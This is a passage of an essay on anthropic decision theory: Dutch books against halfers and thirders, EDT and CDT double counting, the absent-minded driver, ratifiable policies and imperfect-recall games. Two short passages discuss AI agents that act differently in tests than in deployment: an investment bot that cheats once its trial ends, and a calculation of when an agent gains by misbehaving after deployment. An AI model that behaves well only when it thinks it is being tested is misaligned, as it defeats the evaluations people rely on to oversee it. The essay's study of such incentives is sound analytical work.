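EDT therefore accepts bet 2 whenever Δ is above 1/3. When Δ is zero, the formula gives −2, the same as CDT. Cooperation in the twins' dilemma requires Δ above 2/3, so an agent whose choices in white and black rooms are linked closely enough to cooperate there will also accept the Dutch book.

### The missing losses

Separating Beauty's payoffs in white rooms from her payoffs in black rooms shows the error. Accepting in black rooms gains 9 in each of the two middle rows of the table, loses 24 in the last row, and does nothing in the first. Averaged over all four rows, it is worth −1.5. When Beauty sees a white room, she rules out the last row, the only one where accepting in a black room loses money. Averaged over the remaining three rows, accepting in black rooms seems to be worth +6. Conitzer calls this a biased selection of the cases where she is in a black room.

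Her information about the white room is good, and she could correctly use it to judge what she does there, because she makes that choice only when she sees white. But her policy for black rooms also applies when she never sees white, and her estimate leaves those cases out. CDT avoids this bias by ignoring the bets in black rooms.

If Beauty expects to accept bet 2 later, refusing bet 1 would replace a certain loss of 2 with an average loss of 3. On Sunday she should instead be willing to pay up to 3 to stop herself from accepting bet 2.

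A Dutch book is less convincing if the bookie knows more than his customer. Conitzer gives a flawed example, proposed by Christopher Hitchcock, in which a bookie offers a thirder one bet on Sunday and another only on Monday. If she knows his plan, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday, so her confidence in heads rises to 1/2 and she declines. The bookie in the white and black rooms doesn't need to know more than Beauty. He could sleep and wake when she does, lose his memory as she does, and offer bet 2 whenever he sees white or black. She learns nothing from the offer that she hasn't already learned from seeing the room, so she can know his strategy from the start and still accept both bets.

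### When do the two counts cancel?

Before Conitzer's paper, there was a good argument that halfers could avoid Dutch books by following EDT. Hitchcock had constructed a Dutch book against halfers in the standard Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that gains 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she can take another that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses 5 either way, because she wakes once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer who follows CDT is indifferent to each bet, so a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept them all.

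A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second bet. If she accepts it now, she expects to accept it on both days if the coin landed tails, so it is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 to her. This defence fails if she also switches to thirding. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses a Dutch book against that combination. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses 20 on heads and gains 5 on tails. As a thirder who follows EDT, she values accepting at (1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × 10 = 0, so a small bonus is enough to make her accept. She again loses about 5 however the coin lands.

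Rachael Briggs proved a general result about these combinations in 2010, which Conitzer explains. Let p be the probability of a world beforehand, n the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and x what the bet pays at each waking. To decide whether to accept, she adds up one of the following quantities over all the worlds and checks whether the sum is positive. (Thirding also divides every probability by the same total, which can't change the sign.)

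| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | p × x | p × n × x |
| Thirding | p × n × x | p × n² × x |

If Sleeping Beauty always accepts the bet, its value is the sum of p × n × x over the coin's outcomes, where p is the outcome's probability, n is the number of times she wakes, and x is what she collects each time. A thirder who follows CDT correctly counts n once, in her beliefs. A halfer who follows EDT also counts it once, in the effect of her choice. They accept the same bets, and Briggs proved that neither is open to a Dutch book. A thirder who follows EDT counts n in both places, and a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all.

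The proof assumes that every waking gives Beauty the same information. If her information varies, n should be the number of wakings with her current information. The result can still hold if her choice in a white room tells her nothing about her choice in a black one. Her expected gain in black rooms is then the same whether she accepts or refuses in the white room, so it cancels out of the comparison. But if the choices are linked, that gain depends on what she decides in the white room and no longer cancels.

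A thirder weights each possible world by the number of wakings in it that she can't tell apart from her present one. When an agent who follows EDT evaluates a choice, she counts every waking where she would choose the same way. In the standard problem, these are the same wakings, so a halfer who follows EDT ignores their number when she forms her beliefs but counts them when she evaluates her choice. In Conitzer's case, each world that Beauty hasn't ruled out contains just one white room, so a halfer has no extra wakings to leave out of her beliefs, but if she follows EDT she still counts the linked choice in the black room.

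In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) argues that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem and that thirders are therefore open to a Dutch book. This fits the table, since a thirder who gives up CDT for EDT counts n twice. Zhang concludes that halfing is correct. But halfing wouldn't protect Beauty from a Dutch book in a white room, where it gives her the same beliefs as thirding.

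A halfer could look for a version of halfing that does give Beauty different beliefs. Conitzer considers one based on Bostrom's *reference classes*, which are groups of observers. Each observer should reason as if she were chosen at random from her class. Suppose Beauty puts white and black wakings in one class and leaves grey ones out. If the second coin landed grey, there is only one waking in her class. On seeing white, she then gives 1/2 to the first row of the table and 1/4 to each of the middle two. Accepting bet 2 is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3 to her, so she refuses. However, the grey room seems to differ from the others only because the bookie doesn't offer a bet there, and Conitzer finds it hard to accept that Beauty's beliefs about a coin should depend on which bets she is offered.

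### Two Beauties with one bank account

Conitzer shows that the same loss of money can happen without the memory loss that makes these examples seem remote from ordinary reasoning. He replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, White and Black. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and with probability 1/2 both wake, in separate rooms. They can't communicate, and each wants to maximise the money in their shared account. On Sunday each accepts half of bet 1, which gains 11 if only one of them wakes and loses 10 if both do. Whenever either of them wakes, a bookie offers her bet 2, which now pays if both are awake.

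When White wakes, she is 2/3 confident that Black is awake too. If she accepts bet 2, she expects Black to accept as well, so she values accepting at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4. Black reasons the same way, and the account loses 2 whatever happens.

White knows who she is, and her only uncertainty is about whether Black is awake. "White is awake" is an ordinary fact about the world, so she updates on it as usual and doesn't have to choose between halfing and thirding. The dispute over Sleeping Beauty therefore can't fully explain the trouble.

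Her estimate is correct for the games in which she wakes. If the twins play 400 games and always accept bet 2, only White wakes in about 100 games, and the account loses 24 on that bet in each. Both wake in about 200, and it gains 18 in each. Only Black wakes in about 100, and it loses 24 in each. Over the 300 games where White wakes, the account gains 1,200, or 4 per game. The average is the same over the 300 games where Black wakes. But the 200 games that make money are included in both averages, while each losing game is included in only one. Over all 400 games, the account loses 1,200, or 3 per game.

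Conitzer is more cautious about this version. A Dutch book against one agent is widely regarded as a sign of irrationality, but two rational agents can both end up worse off than they needed to be, as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do. Unlike those players, however, White and Black want exactly the same thing. The bookie's extra knowledge also isn't essential, since two bookies who share an account could each accompany one twin and offer her the bets. He concludes that the argument is a serious objection to EDT, though he doesn't think it applies when a choice is evidence about something like a brain lesion or a demon's prediction.

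### Calculators and proofs

Paul Christiano has argued more generally that EDT "double counts" if it uses updated beliefs. In his main example, which DiGiovanni discusses, an agent can bet on a mathematical statement that it initially considers 50% likely. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then outputs "true". Intuitively, the agent should now bet as though the statement were 99% likely.

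Suppose 1,000 copies, scattered over a large universe, each have their own calculator and care about their combined winnings. If the statement is true, about 990 of them see "true". If it is false, about 10 do. Each copy that sees "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. This is a bad bet for someone who is 99% confident, but a copy that updates and follows EDT values it at 0.99 × 990 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about +$880. Before the copies look at their calculators, the policy of taking the bet is worth ½ × 990 − ½ × 10,000 = −$4,505. The updated copy counts the calculator's reliability twice, once in its confidence that the statement is true and again in the number of copies it expects to win with it. It would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, while a person betting alone would stop at $99.

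The copies can avoid the mistake in this case by linking their choices more widely. A copy that sees "true" might expect the copies that see "false" to take the mirror-image bet against the statement. Then about 990 copies win and 10 lose whether the statement is true or false, for a total of 990 − 10,000 = −$9,010. The agent therefore refuses the bet, whatever it believes about the statement. The outcome depends on which copies are linked as well as how strong the link is.

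A proof can cause the same trouble as a calculator. Suppose two copies share an account and each works on a different conjecture. The conjectures are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and a copy will prove its own if it is true. A copy that finds a proof can take a bet that wins $7 if the other conjecture is also true and loses $12 if it isn't. If the other conjecture is true, the other copy also has a proof and faces the same choice, so a copy following EDT counts both wins and values accepting at ½ × 14 − ½ × 12 = +$1. But both conjectures are true only a quarter of the time, and exactly one is true half the time, so the policy of accepting is worth ¼ × 14 − ½ × 12 = −$2.50.

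### Is the sure loss a sign of irrationality?

DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with updating by distinguishing agents that can bind themselves in advance from agents that can't. A Beauty who can bind herself on Sunday will see that taking both bets loses money, and will commit to refusing the second. A Beauty who can't has to decide when she wakes, with the beliefs she has then, and she considers the second bet a good one. On this view, the fact that the two bets together lose money doesn't show that she is wrong to take the second, because she no longer has any reason to judge it from Sunday's standpoint.

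He finds support in Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, the view that an agent's selves at different times are related much as different people are. A group can predictably do badly without any of its members being irrational. If the same is true of one person's successive selves, a Dutch book spread over several days is little evidence of irrationality.

This answer is harder to accept for White and Black. They are already different people, so Hedden's view doesn't change their case, and they don't have the conflict of interest that usually explains why rational people do badly together. A defender of EDT has to accept that two agents with the same goal, who make no mistake about the facts or the rules, can each be rational in contributing to a guaranteed loss. That isn't contradictory, since White's +4 is a true average over the games she is awake in, but she also cares about the account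 in the other games.

DiGiovanni's other main argument is that beliefs shouldn't depend on decision theory. If followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT halfers, as Briggs's result might suggest, then an agent undecided between CDT and EDT would have to adjust its confidence in heads according to how plausible it found each theory. Its beliefs might also have to change with how much it cared about its copies, since an agent that doesn't care what they win has nothing to count twice. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where our beliefs about the world should depend on our values in this way.

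One commenter on the essay compared the situation to making purple paint. We can add the red before or after the blue, but if we add it both times, the paint won't be purple. Similarly, we can include the number of wakings in Beauty's probabilities or in her payoffs, but including it in both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni replied that this assumes beliefs and decisions aim at the same product, which he denies. He thinks a theory of belief should describe the world as well as it can, and that how best to act on those beliefs is a separate question.

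He also argues that the pragmatic case for halfing fails by its own standard. If we choose beliefs because they lead to good results, as judged beforehand, Conitzer's case shows that EDT with halfing doesn't reliably produce them. This is a fair point against halfing, but it doesn't apply to agents that don't update at all. DiGiovanni notes that even the mildest form of halfing rules out worlds where nobody has one's present observations, though he thinks that in practice it has very similar implications to not updating. In the white room, the two lead to different choices. A halfer rules out the world with a black Monday and a grey Tuesday and accepts bet 2, while an agent that doesn't update keeps that world in its calculation and refuses.

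### Ways to avoid the loss

An EDT agent can avoid losing Conitzer's bets by denying that its choice in a white room is evidence about its choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable when the rooms differ only in colour. In the twins' dilemma, copies that treated their choices in rooms 1 and 2 as unrelated would also defect as soon as they read their room numbers. Denying the link wouldn't help in the green rooms or with the calculators, where the linked copies all have the same information.

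An agent that combines CDT with thirding also avoids the Dutch book, since it values bet 2 at −2. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that this combination always achieves the best expected total when the payoffs from separate choices add up. However, CDT agents defect even against exact copies of themselves.

In the green rooms a single refusal cancels the deal, so the payoffs don't simply add up. If a thirder who follows CDT thinks the other copies in green rooms will all say yes, its own yes will cause the deal to happen, so it values saying yes at +$5.60, as an EDT agent does. If it thinks another copy will refuse, its own answer makes no difference. These copies could all refuse, but they could also all say yes and lose $20 on average. Double counting can therefore happen to any agent, whether it follows EDT or CDT, that credits its own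 choice with the whole of a joint result, either because the choices are correlated or because each one is causally decisive.

Another remedy is to divide the responsibility. Bostrom suggested this to Yudkowsky for the paperclip version, and Armstrong has considered it too. After heads, each of the 18 copies that say yes takes credit for 1/18 of a paperclip. After tails, each of the 2 copies takes the blame for half of the three lost paperclips. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × (1/18) − 0.1 × (3/2) = −0.1, so the copies refuse. For Conitzer's bets, each accepted bet is credited with half of the joint gain of 18, so bet 2 is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2.

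Unlike CDT, dividing responsibility lets exact copies cooperate. The twins' dilemma always has two deciders, so dividing by two turns payoffs of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting into 1.5 and 1, and cooperation stays ahead. But "responsibility" can't have its usual meaning here, since each copy in a green room could have stopped the whole deal. The agent also has to know what to divide by, which is 18 if all the green copies vote and 1 if the experimenter asks a single copy chosen at random. If copies match only some of the time, it isn't clear how many should share responsibility. Yudkowsky didn't like the suggestion. It does look like a correction worked backwards from the right answer, since thirding multiplies a world's weight by the number of copies and the division then cancels that factor.

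An agent can instead choose a policy by its prior beliefs, without updating on what it sees. It then values saying yes in the green rooms at −$20 and always accepting bet 2 at −3, so it refuses both. Christiano thinks an EDT agent shouldn't use updated beliefs to calculate expected utility, because the calculation already accounts for how many copies see what it sees.

Not updating also makes the decision less sensitive to Δ. Accepting bet 2 in white rooms is then worth −1.5 by itself, and the linked choice in black rooms adds −1.5Δ. The advantage of accepting is therefore −1.5(1 + Δ), which is never positive. An agent that updates has to work out whether Δ is above or below 1/3, but an agent that uses its prior beliefs can refuse without estimating Δ.

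An agent that doesn't update acts partly on account of worlds it knows to be unreal. In a white room, Beauty can see that the coins didn't land black and grey. She still refuses a bet she would otherwise accept, because if they had landed that way, accepting in a black room would have cost her. DiGiovanni is willing to stop updating from now on if he expects that to help him in future, but he says he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds.

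She also needs to know which prior to use. As the two conjectures show, going back to before one looked at the room isn't always enough, and an agent may have to set aside a proof as well. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay asked how far back to go. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves that if he ever decides to stop updating, he will use the beliefs he has today. When that day comes, he might reflect that at fifteen, if he had heard of the idea, he would have resolved to use the beliefs he had then, and wonder why he shouldn't honour that resolution instead. DiGiovanni answered that he isn't bound by a promise his younger self never made, and that breaking a hypothetical promise isn't a mistake from his current perspective.

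## Can copies that decide separately reach the best joint policy?

An agent that chooses one policy for all its copies before they wake only has to find the best policy. Copies that decide after waking have a harder problem, because each controls only its own act and must rely on beliefs about where it might be and guesses about what the others will do. Even if they all want to maximize the same total payoff, they could fail to carry out the plan the agent would have chosen for them.

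### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

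The driver's selves at the two intersections are exact copies, like Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) calls his condition *absentmindedness*, a kind of forgetting in which a player can't tell whether she has been in the same situation before. Someone who forgets her first move but knows she is making her second isn't absentminded in this sense.

If the driver always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

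4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

Now suppose he is on the road, expects to follow this plan, and reaches an intersection. If he is a thirder, he compares the expected number of visits to each intersection, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. He is therefore 3/5 confident that he is at the first and 2/5 confident that he is at the second. If he also follows CDT, he considers changing only the choice in front of him. Continuing at the first intersection takes him to the second, where he will exit a third of the time, so it is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. Overall, his options are worth

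continue: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5
exit: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.

The driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to depart from the plan, though he has no positive reason to follow it either. Any other plan would give him a reason to depart from it. For example, if he expected always to continue, he would think each intersection equally likely, and exiting would be worth 2 against 1 for continuing. If he expected always to exit, he would know that he was at the first intersection, and that continuing now would get him home. Philosophers call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else, so continuing with probability 2/3 is the driver's only ratifiable policy.

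A thirder who follows EDT makes the same double-counting mistake here as the copies in the green rooms. He treats his choice as settling what he does at both intersections, so he values continuing with probability q at (3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q). This is highest at q = 1/3, but switching to that policy would lower his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.

### What is a label worth?

Suppose someone puts up signs marked 1 and 2 at the intersections. The driver continues at 1, exits at 2, and gets 4. He already knew that the road had two exits and where each one led, so the signs give him only indexical information. That information raises his expected payoff by 8/3.

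Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure such gains by the *value of recall*, which is the best payoff with perfect memory divided by the best payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 3. They also prove a limit on how much absentmindedness can lower the payoff. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, and if he tosses a fair coin at each, he does this a quarter of the time. His average payoff is then at least a quarter of the 4 he would get with perfect memory, so the ratio can't exceed 4.

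No single limit on the ratio holds for all problems. In another of their examples, Lenny must press left several times and then right the same number of times, and his memory is wiped after every press. With ten presses, he can do no better than press at random, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If he had a counter showing which press he was on, he would always succeed.

On the other hand, Berker and colleagues prove that an agent can do just as well without memory if it never faces the same situation twice and its problem involves no chance events. The agent knows its own plan, so it can work out what it must have done.

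Memory can also be valuable because it preserves information about chance events. Suppose Dory sees one of n equally likely symbols and has to name it twice, but forgets it after naming it once. She knows that she is on her second attempt, so she has all the indexical information she needs. But she no longer knows which symbol she saw, so her chance of naming it correctly both times falls from 1 to 1/n. The value of recall can therefore include more than the value of knowing where one is.

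Indexical information can also do harm if other people respond to it. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who considers giving money to an investment bot after a free trial. If the bot can't tell the trial from real investing, it behaves honestly in both, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice can then trust it, and both gain. If the bot knows when the trial is over, it will cheat then. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off.

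### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 is an instance of a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein proved. If exact copies make every decision in a problem, share one measure of success, and can randomise independently, then every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for an agent that combines CDT with thirding.

To see why, we can redo the driver's calculation for any p. Continuing is better by 4 − 3p at the first intersection and worse by 3 at the second. A thirder gives these intersections credences of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), so the advantage of continuing is

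(4 − 3p − 3p)/(1 + p) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of the payoff curve the driver drew in the bar. The denominator, the expected number of intersections he reaches, is always positive. CDT with thirding therefore favours continuing exactly when a slightly higher p would have been a better plan.

This works because, when the driver raises p by a tiny amount ε, the probability that he changes his act at both intersections is proportional to ε², which is negligible. The slope of his expected payoff is therefore the sum of the effects of changing one act at a time, each weighted by how often he reaches that intersection. CDT evaluates the effect of changing one act at a time, and thirding provides the weights.

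Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022), turned this into an exact test. Let E[u | π] be the expected utility of a policy π, and let ∂/∂π(a) be its rate of change as the agent shifts probability towards the act a. A policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding if and only if

∂E[u | π]/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

The condition is that no small shift towards any act would improve the policy. The best policy must meet this condition, since otherwise a small shift would improve it.

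### Stable policies that aren't the best

The converse is false, because a policy can beat everything close to it and still be much worse than a distant alternative. In the game where two copies in blank rooms get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise, suppose each presses button 1 with probability p. Each then expects 100p² + 200(1 − p)² dollars, and the slope is 600p − 400. The slope is positive when p is above 2/3, so always pressing button 1 beats all nearby policies, but it earns each copy $100 instead of the $200 from always pressing button 2.

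| Probability of pressing button 1 | Each copy expects | What a CDT copy thinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | Button 2 is better, because the other copy will press it |
| 2/3 | $66.67 | The buttons are equally good |
| 1 | $100 | Button 1 is better, because the other copy will press it |

All three policies are ratifiable, and the middle one is the worst policy the copies could follow. If both copies expect button 1, both will press it and their expectations will be correct, but this is an inferior equilibrium because they could have had twice as much. Raising the $200 to a million dollars wouldn't help, since a copy certain that the other will press button 1 still gets nothing by pressing button 2.

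EDT copies in blank rooms don't get stuck this way. They know they will match, so they compare $100 for button 1 with $200 for button 2 and press button 2. If the rooms have numbers, pressing button 2 is worth at least 200Δ dollars, whatever else a copy believes, and pressing button 1 is worth at most $100. EDT copies therefore can't get stuck on button 1 if Δ is above 1/2, but they can if it is lower.

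Game theorists usually assume that Δ is zero between different observations. Berker and colleagues define an *EDT equilibrium* as a policy that the agent can't improve by changing its response to only one observation. They judge improvement by the expected payoff beforehand, so this version of EDT doesn't double-count. Pressing button 2 is the only EDT equilibrium in blank rooms, but in numbered rooms pressing button 1 is one too. Under this definition, EDT copies therefore lose their advantage over CDT copies when the rooms are numbered.

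An agent can also get stuck with itself. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study AI agents that can't tell a test from real use. In a simple example, an agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well, but nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5, and at most two tests in all. Suppose the tester decides on the second test with the same probability of 4/5, and the agent behaves well with probability g each time. It then expects

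(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g),

where the first bracket is its chance of being deployed. The best value of g is about 0.55, which gives 2.43. But always behaving badly gives 2, and that is ratifiable as well. An agent that expects to misbehave every time sees little point in passing the present test, because it will probably face another and fail it.

Remembering more can make worse policies stable. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and gets $100 for left both times, $1 for right and then left, and nothing otherwise. If it forgets its first choice, left is better the second time whatever it did before, so left is better the first time too, and the only stable policy earns $100. If it remembers, it can also settle on going right and then left, while intending to go right second if it had gone left first. Going left first would then earn nothing, so the agent goes right first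 and collects $1. Because it never goes left first, it never has to reconsider what it would do afterward.

Berker and colleagues, who found this kind of case, exclude it by requiring an agent to allow for small mistakes that could lead it into any situation. An agent that might go left by accident has a reason to plan sensibly for what to do after going left. They prove that this requirement removes every inferior equilibrium when a lone agent has perfect memory, but not when its memory has improved and is still imperfect.

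### Copies as a team

Economists had already studied groups of this kind made up of ordinary people rather than copies. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) concerns people who share a goal but have different information. For example, a firm's sales staff and factory managers may all want the highest profit, but each group has to act on only what it sees in its own part of the business.

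A team chooses a rule for each member that assigns an action to each thing the member might observe. The rules are *person-by-person optimal* if no member could improve the result by changing only their own rule, and *team optimal* if no combination of changes would improve it. Team optimal rules are always person-by-person optimal, but person-by-person optimal rules may not be team optimal. For example, two people might both press button 1 when they could improve the result only by switching buttons at the same time.

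Radner found that this gap disappears, under mild conditions, when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' acts. Person-by-person optimal rules are then also team optimal. Concave means roughly that the payoff has a single peak, with no dips on the way up. Suppose two members choose amounts of effort x and y, and the team earns 12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy. The first member's best effort is (12 − y)/2, and the second's is (12 − x)/2. Only x = y = 4 satisfies both conditions, and it earns 48, the most the team can get. Members who keep adjusting to each other will end up there. But in the two-button problem, members can't move gradually from button 1 to button 2 without passing through policies that often produce mismatches.

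Copies with numbers on their walls form a team in this sense because each number can have its own rule, while copies in blank rooms must all follow the same rule. Tewolde and colleagues describe both cases with the same mathematics, treating a team as a single player who forgets, when acting for one member, what it saw while acting for another. The gap between person-by-person and team optimality can therefore also arise for a single forgetful player. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that such a player can choose the best act in every situation and still miss the best overall plan, even if it is never absentminded.

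### When the other copy only partly follows

So far, exact copies of the agent have made every decision. But a predictor isn't obviously a copy of the person it predicts, and a twin may match an agent only some of the time. One way to extend the result to these cases is to imagine that the predictor and the twin work by simulating the agent.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs a simulation of the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulation leaves the $1,000 alone. An agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it gives each a probability of 1/2, and cares about the real agent's money in both cases, leaving the $1,000 has a higher expected value by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. So CDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the agent's choice might cause the predictor to fill it.

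An imperfect twin is similar. Suppose that with probability q the twin does whatever a simulation of the agent does, and otherwise chooses independently. A thirder is then q/(1 + q) confident of being the simulation. In the twins' dilemma, cooperating gains the agent 3 if it is the simulation and costs it 2 if it is itself, so the advantage of cooperating is

(3q − 2)/(1 + q).

The dependence Δ between the twins is q, so CDT with these beliefs cooperates when Δ is above 2/3, just as EDT does.

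Cooper and colleagues examine the limits of this method. They describe the link with a *dependence function* F, which gives the other's policy for each policy the agent might follow. Their main example is a twins' dilemma between Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to face the choice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting and 3 if Theodora cooperates.

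Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability F(p), which rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², where F(p) is squared because Theodora has to cooperate twice. Always defecting and always cooperating both give Dorothea 25/12, or about 2.08.

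A simple mechanism would produce exactly this function. At each waking, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she does what most of them do, and otherwise she does the opposite. Two wakings give six simulated Dorotheas, and the real one brings the total to seven. A thirder in Dorothea's position is therefore 6/7 confident that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. Multiplying these together gives 4p(1 − p)F(p). If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating simply costs her 2. The overall advantage of cooperating is

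(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This is the slope of her expected payoff divided by 7, just as the driver's calculation gave the slope divided by the number of intersections he expected to reach. Three policies are ratifiable.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | How CDT compares the two acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Defecting is better |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | They are equally good |
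| about 0.88 | 2.19 | They are equally good |

The policy near 0.88 is the best possible, and the one near 0.36 is the worst. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because if the other two simulations are sure to cooperate, a single defection changes nothing. If Dorothea adjusts her policy gradually, she will settle near 0.88 when she starts above 0.36 and end up always defecting when she starts below it.

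### How general is this?

Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence function can come from a fixed number of simulations only if we can write it as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. For example, suppose another player cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent cooperates. She always defects if the agent always defects, so she must defect whenever all her simulations of the agent do. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the formula requires her to cooperate with certainty, but she can't, because there is some chance that all the simulations defect.

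In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both wakings is the same, so F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The best policy is to try to cooperate every time, for a payoff of 2.9. No fixed number of simulations can produce a square root exactly, but a large number can come very close, and CDT with thirding then recommends cooperating.

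Cooper and colleagues also found a method that needs no simulations. They weight each place where Dorothea might be by how much the policy followed there changes when hers changes slightly. In the medicated version, these weights make her 5/6 confident that she is Theodora. If she is, cooperating gains her 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If she isn't, she loses 2. Cooperating is therefore better by (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

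They prove that this works whenever the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every policy. A policy is then ratifiable if and only if no small shift towards any act would improve it. All ex ante optimal policies are therefore ratifiable, but inferior policies like Dorothea's can be too.

It is less clear that anyone should hold these beliefs. Theodora could instead run four simulations at each waking and ignore one, which would raise Dorothea's credence from 6/7 to 8/9 without changing anything Theodora does. The ratifiable policies stay the same, so the credence seems to be a feature of the model more than an estimate of a fact. Cooper and colleagues suggest in defense of these beliefs that if something is certain to act exactly as an agent does, the agent should perhaps treat it as a copy of itself. That is plausible for a perfect predictor but harder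 to accept for a sleepy twin whose choices follow a cubic curve.

They do at least require that the beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so an agent can't adjust its beliefs to get whatever recommendation it likes. This is why the method fails when the dependence function jumps. Suppose cooperating costs an agent $1, and a predictor awards a prize only if the agent's probability of cooperating is *exactly* 1/2. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy whether the prize is $10 or $20. A CDT agent will toss the coin only if it is indifferent, so the possible effect on the prize has to balance the possible cost of $1. Beliefs that balance them when the prize is $10 can't also do so when it is $20.

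Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, for some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy ratifiable. They call beliefs reasonable if those beliefs give some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that can't arise.

The method also fails when copies can't randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A predictor simulates it and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, the agent should pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If they share the same random results, they always pick the same box, so the agent finds it empty and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects each box to hold $3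 half the time. It therefore expects taking a box to gain it 50 cents on average if it is the real agent, and to make no difference if it is the simulation. So it takes a box if it has any chance of being the real agent.

### Adding numbers and colours

Cooper and colleagues mostly ignore what the copies see, but they explain in an appendix that ordinary rules for self-locating belief can keep copies who see different things from reaching the best policy. Suppose one twin in the dilemma wears red shoes and the other wears blue. The twin who sees that her shoes are red will normally be certain that she isn't the twin in blue, so CDT tells her to defect even if the two are sure to act alike. To recover the best policy, she has to give some probability to being the twin in blue, even though she can see that her own shoes are red.

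The appendix extends the theorem to agents with several possible observations by treating each observation separately. Let π(a | o) be the probability of act a after observation o. A policy is ratifiable if and only if

∂E[u | π]/∂π(a | o) ≤ 0 for every act a and every observation o.

As before, every ex ante optimal policy passes the test, provided the dependence functions have slopes. But the test changes the response to one observation at a time and leaves the others fixed, so passing it is a form of person-by-person optimality. In Dai's game, two numbered copies win $10 each if they choose different options. If both ignore their numbers and toss coins, each expects $5 from either option, and neither can do better by changing only its own rule. Yet they would win every time if they used their numbers to choose different options.

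### How hard is it to find the best policy?

An agent using UDT1.1 avoids these traps by comparing whole policies, but there may be far too many to compare. The driver had to maximise 4p − 3p², which takes one line of calculus. Tewolde and colleagues explain that any problem of this kind amounts to maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, and that any polynomial could arise. Finding the maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

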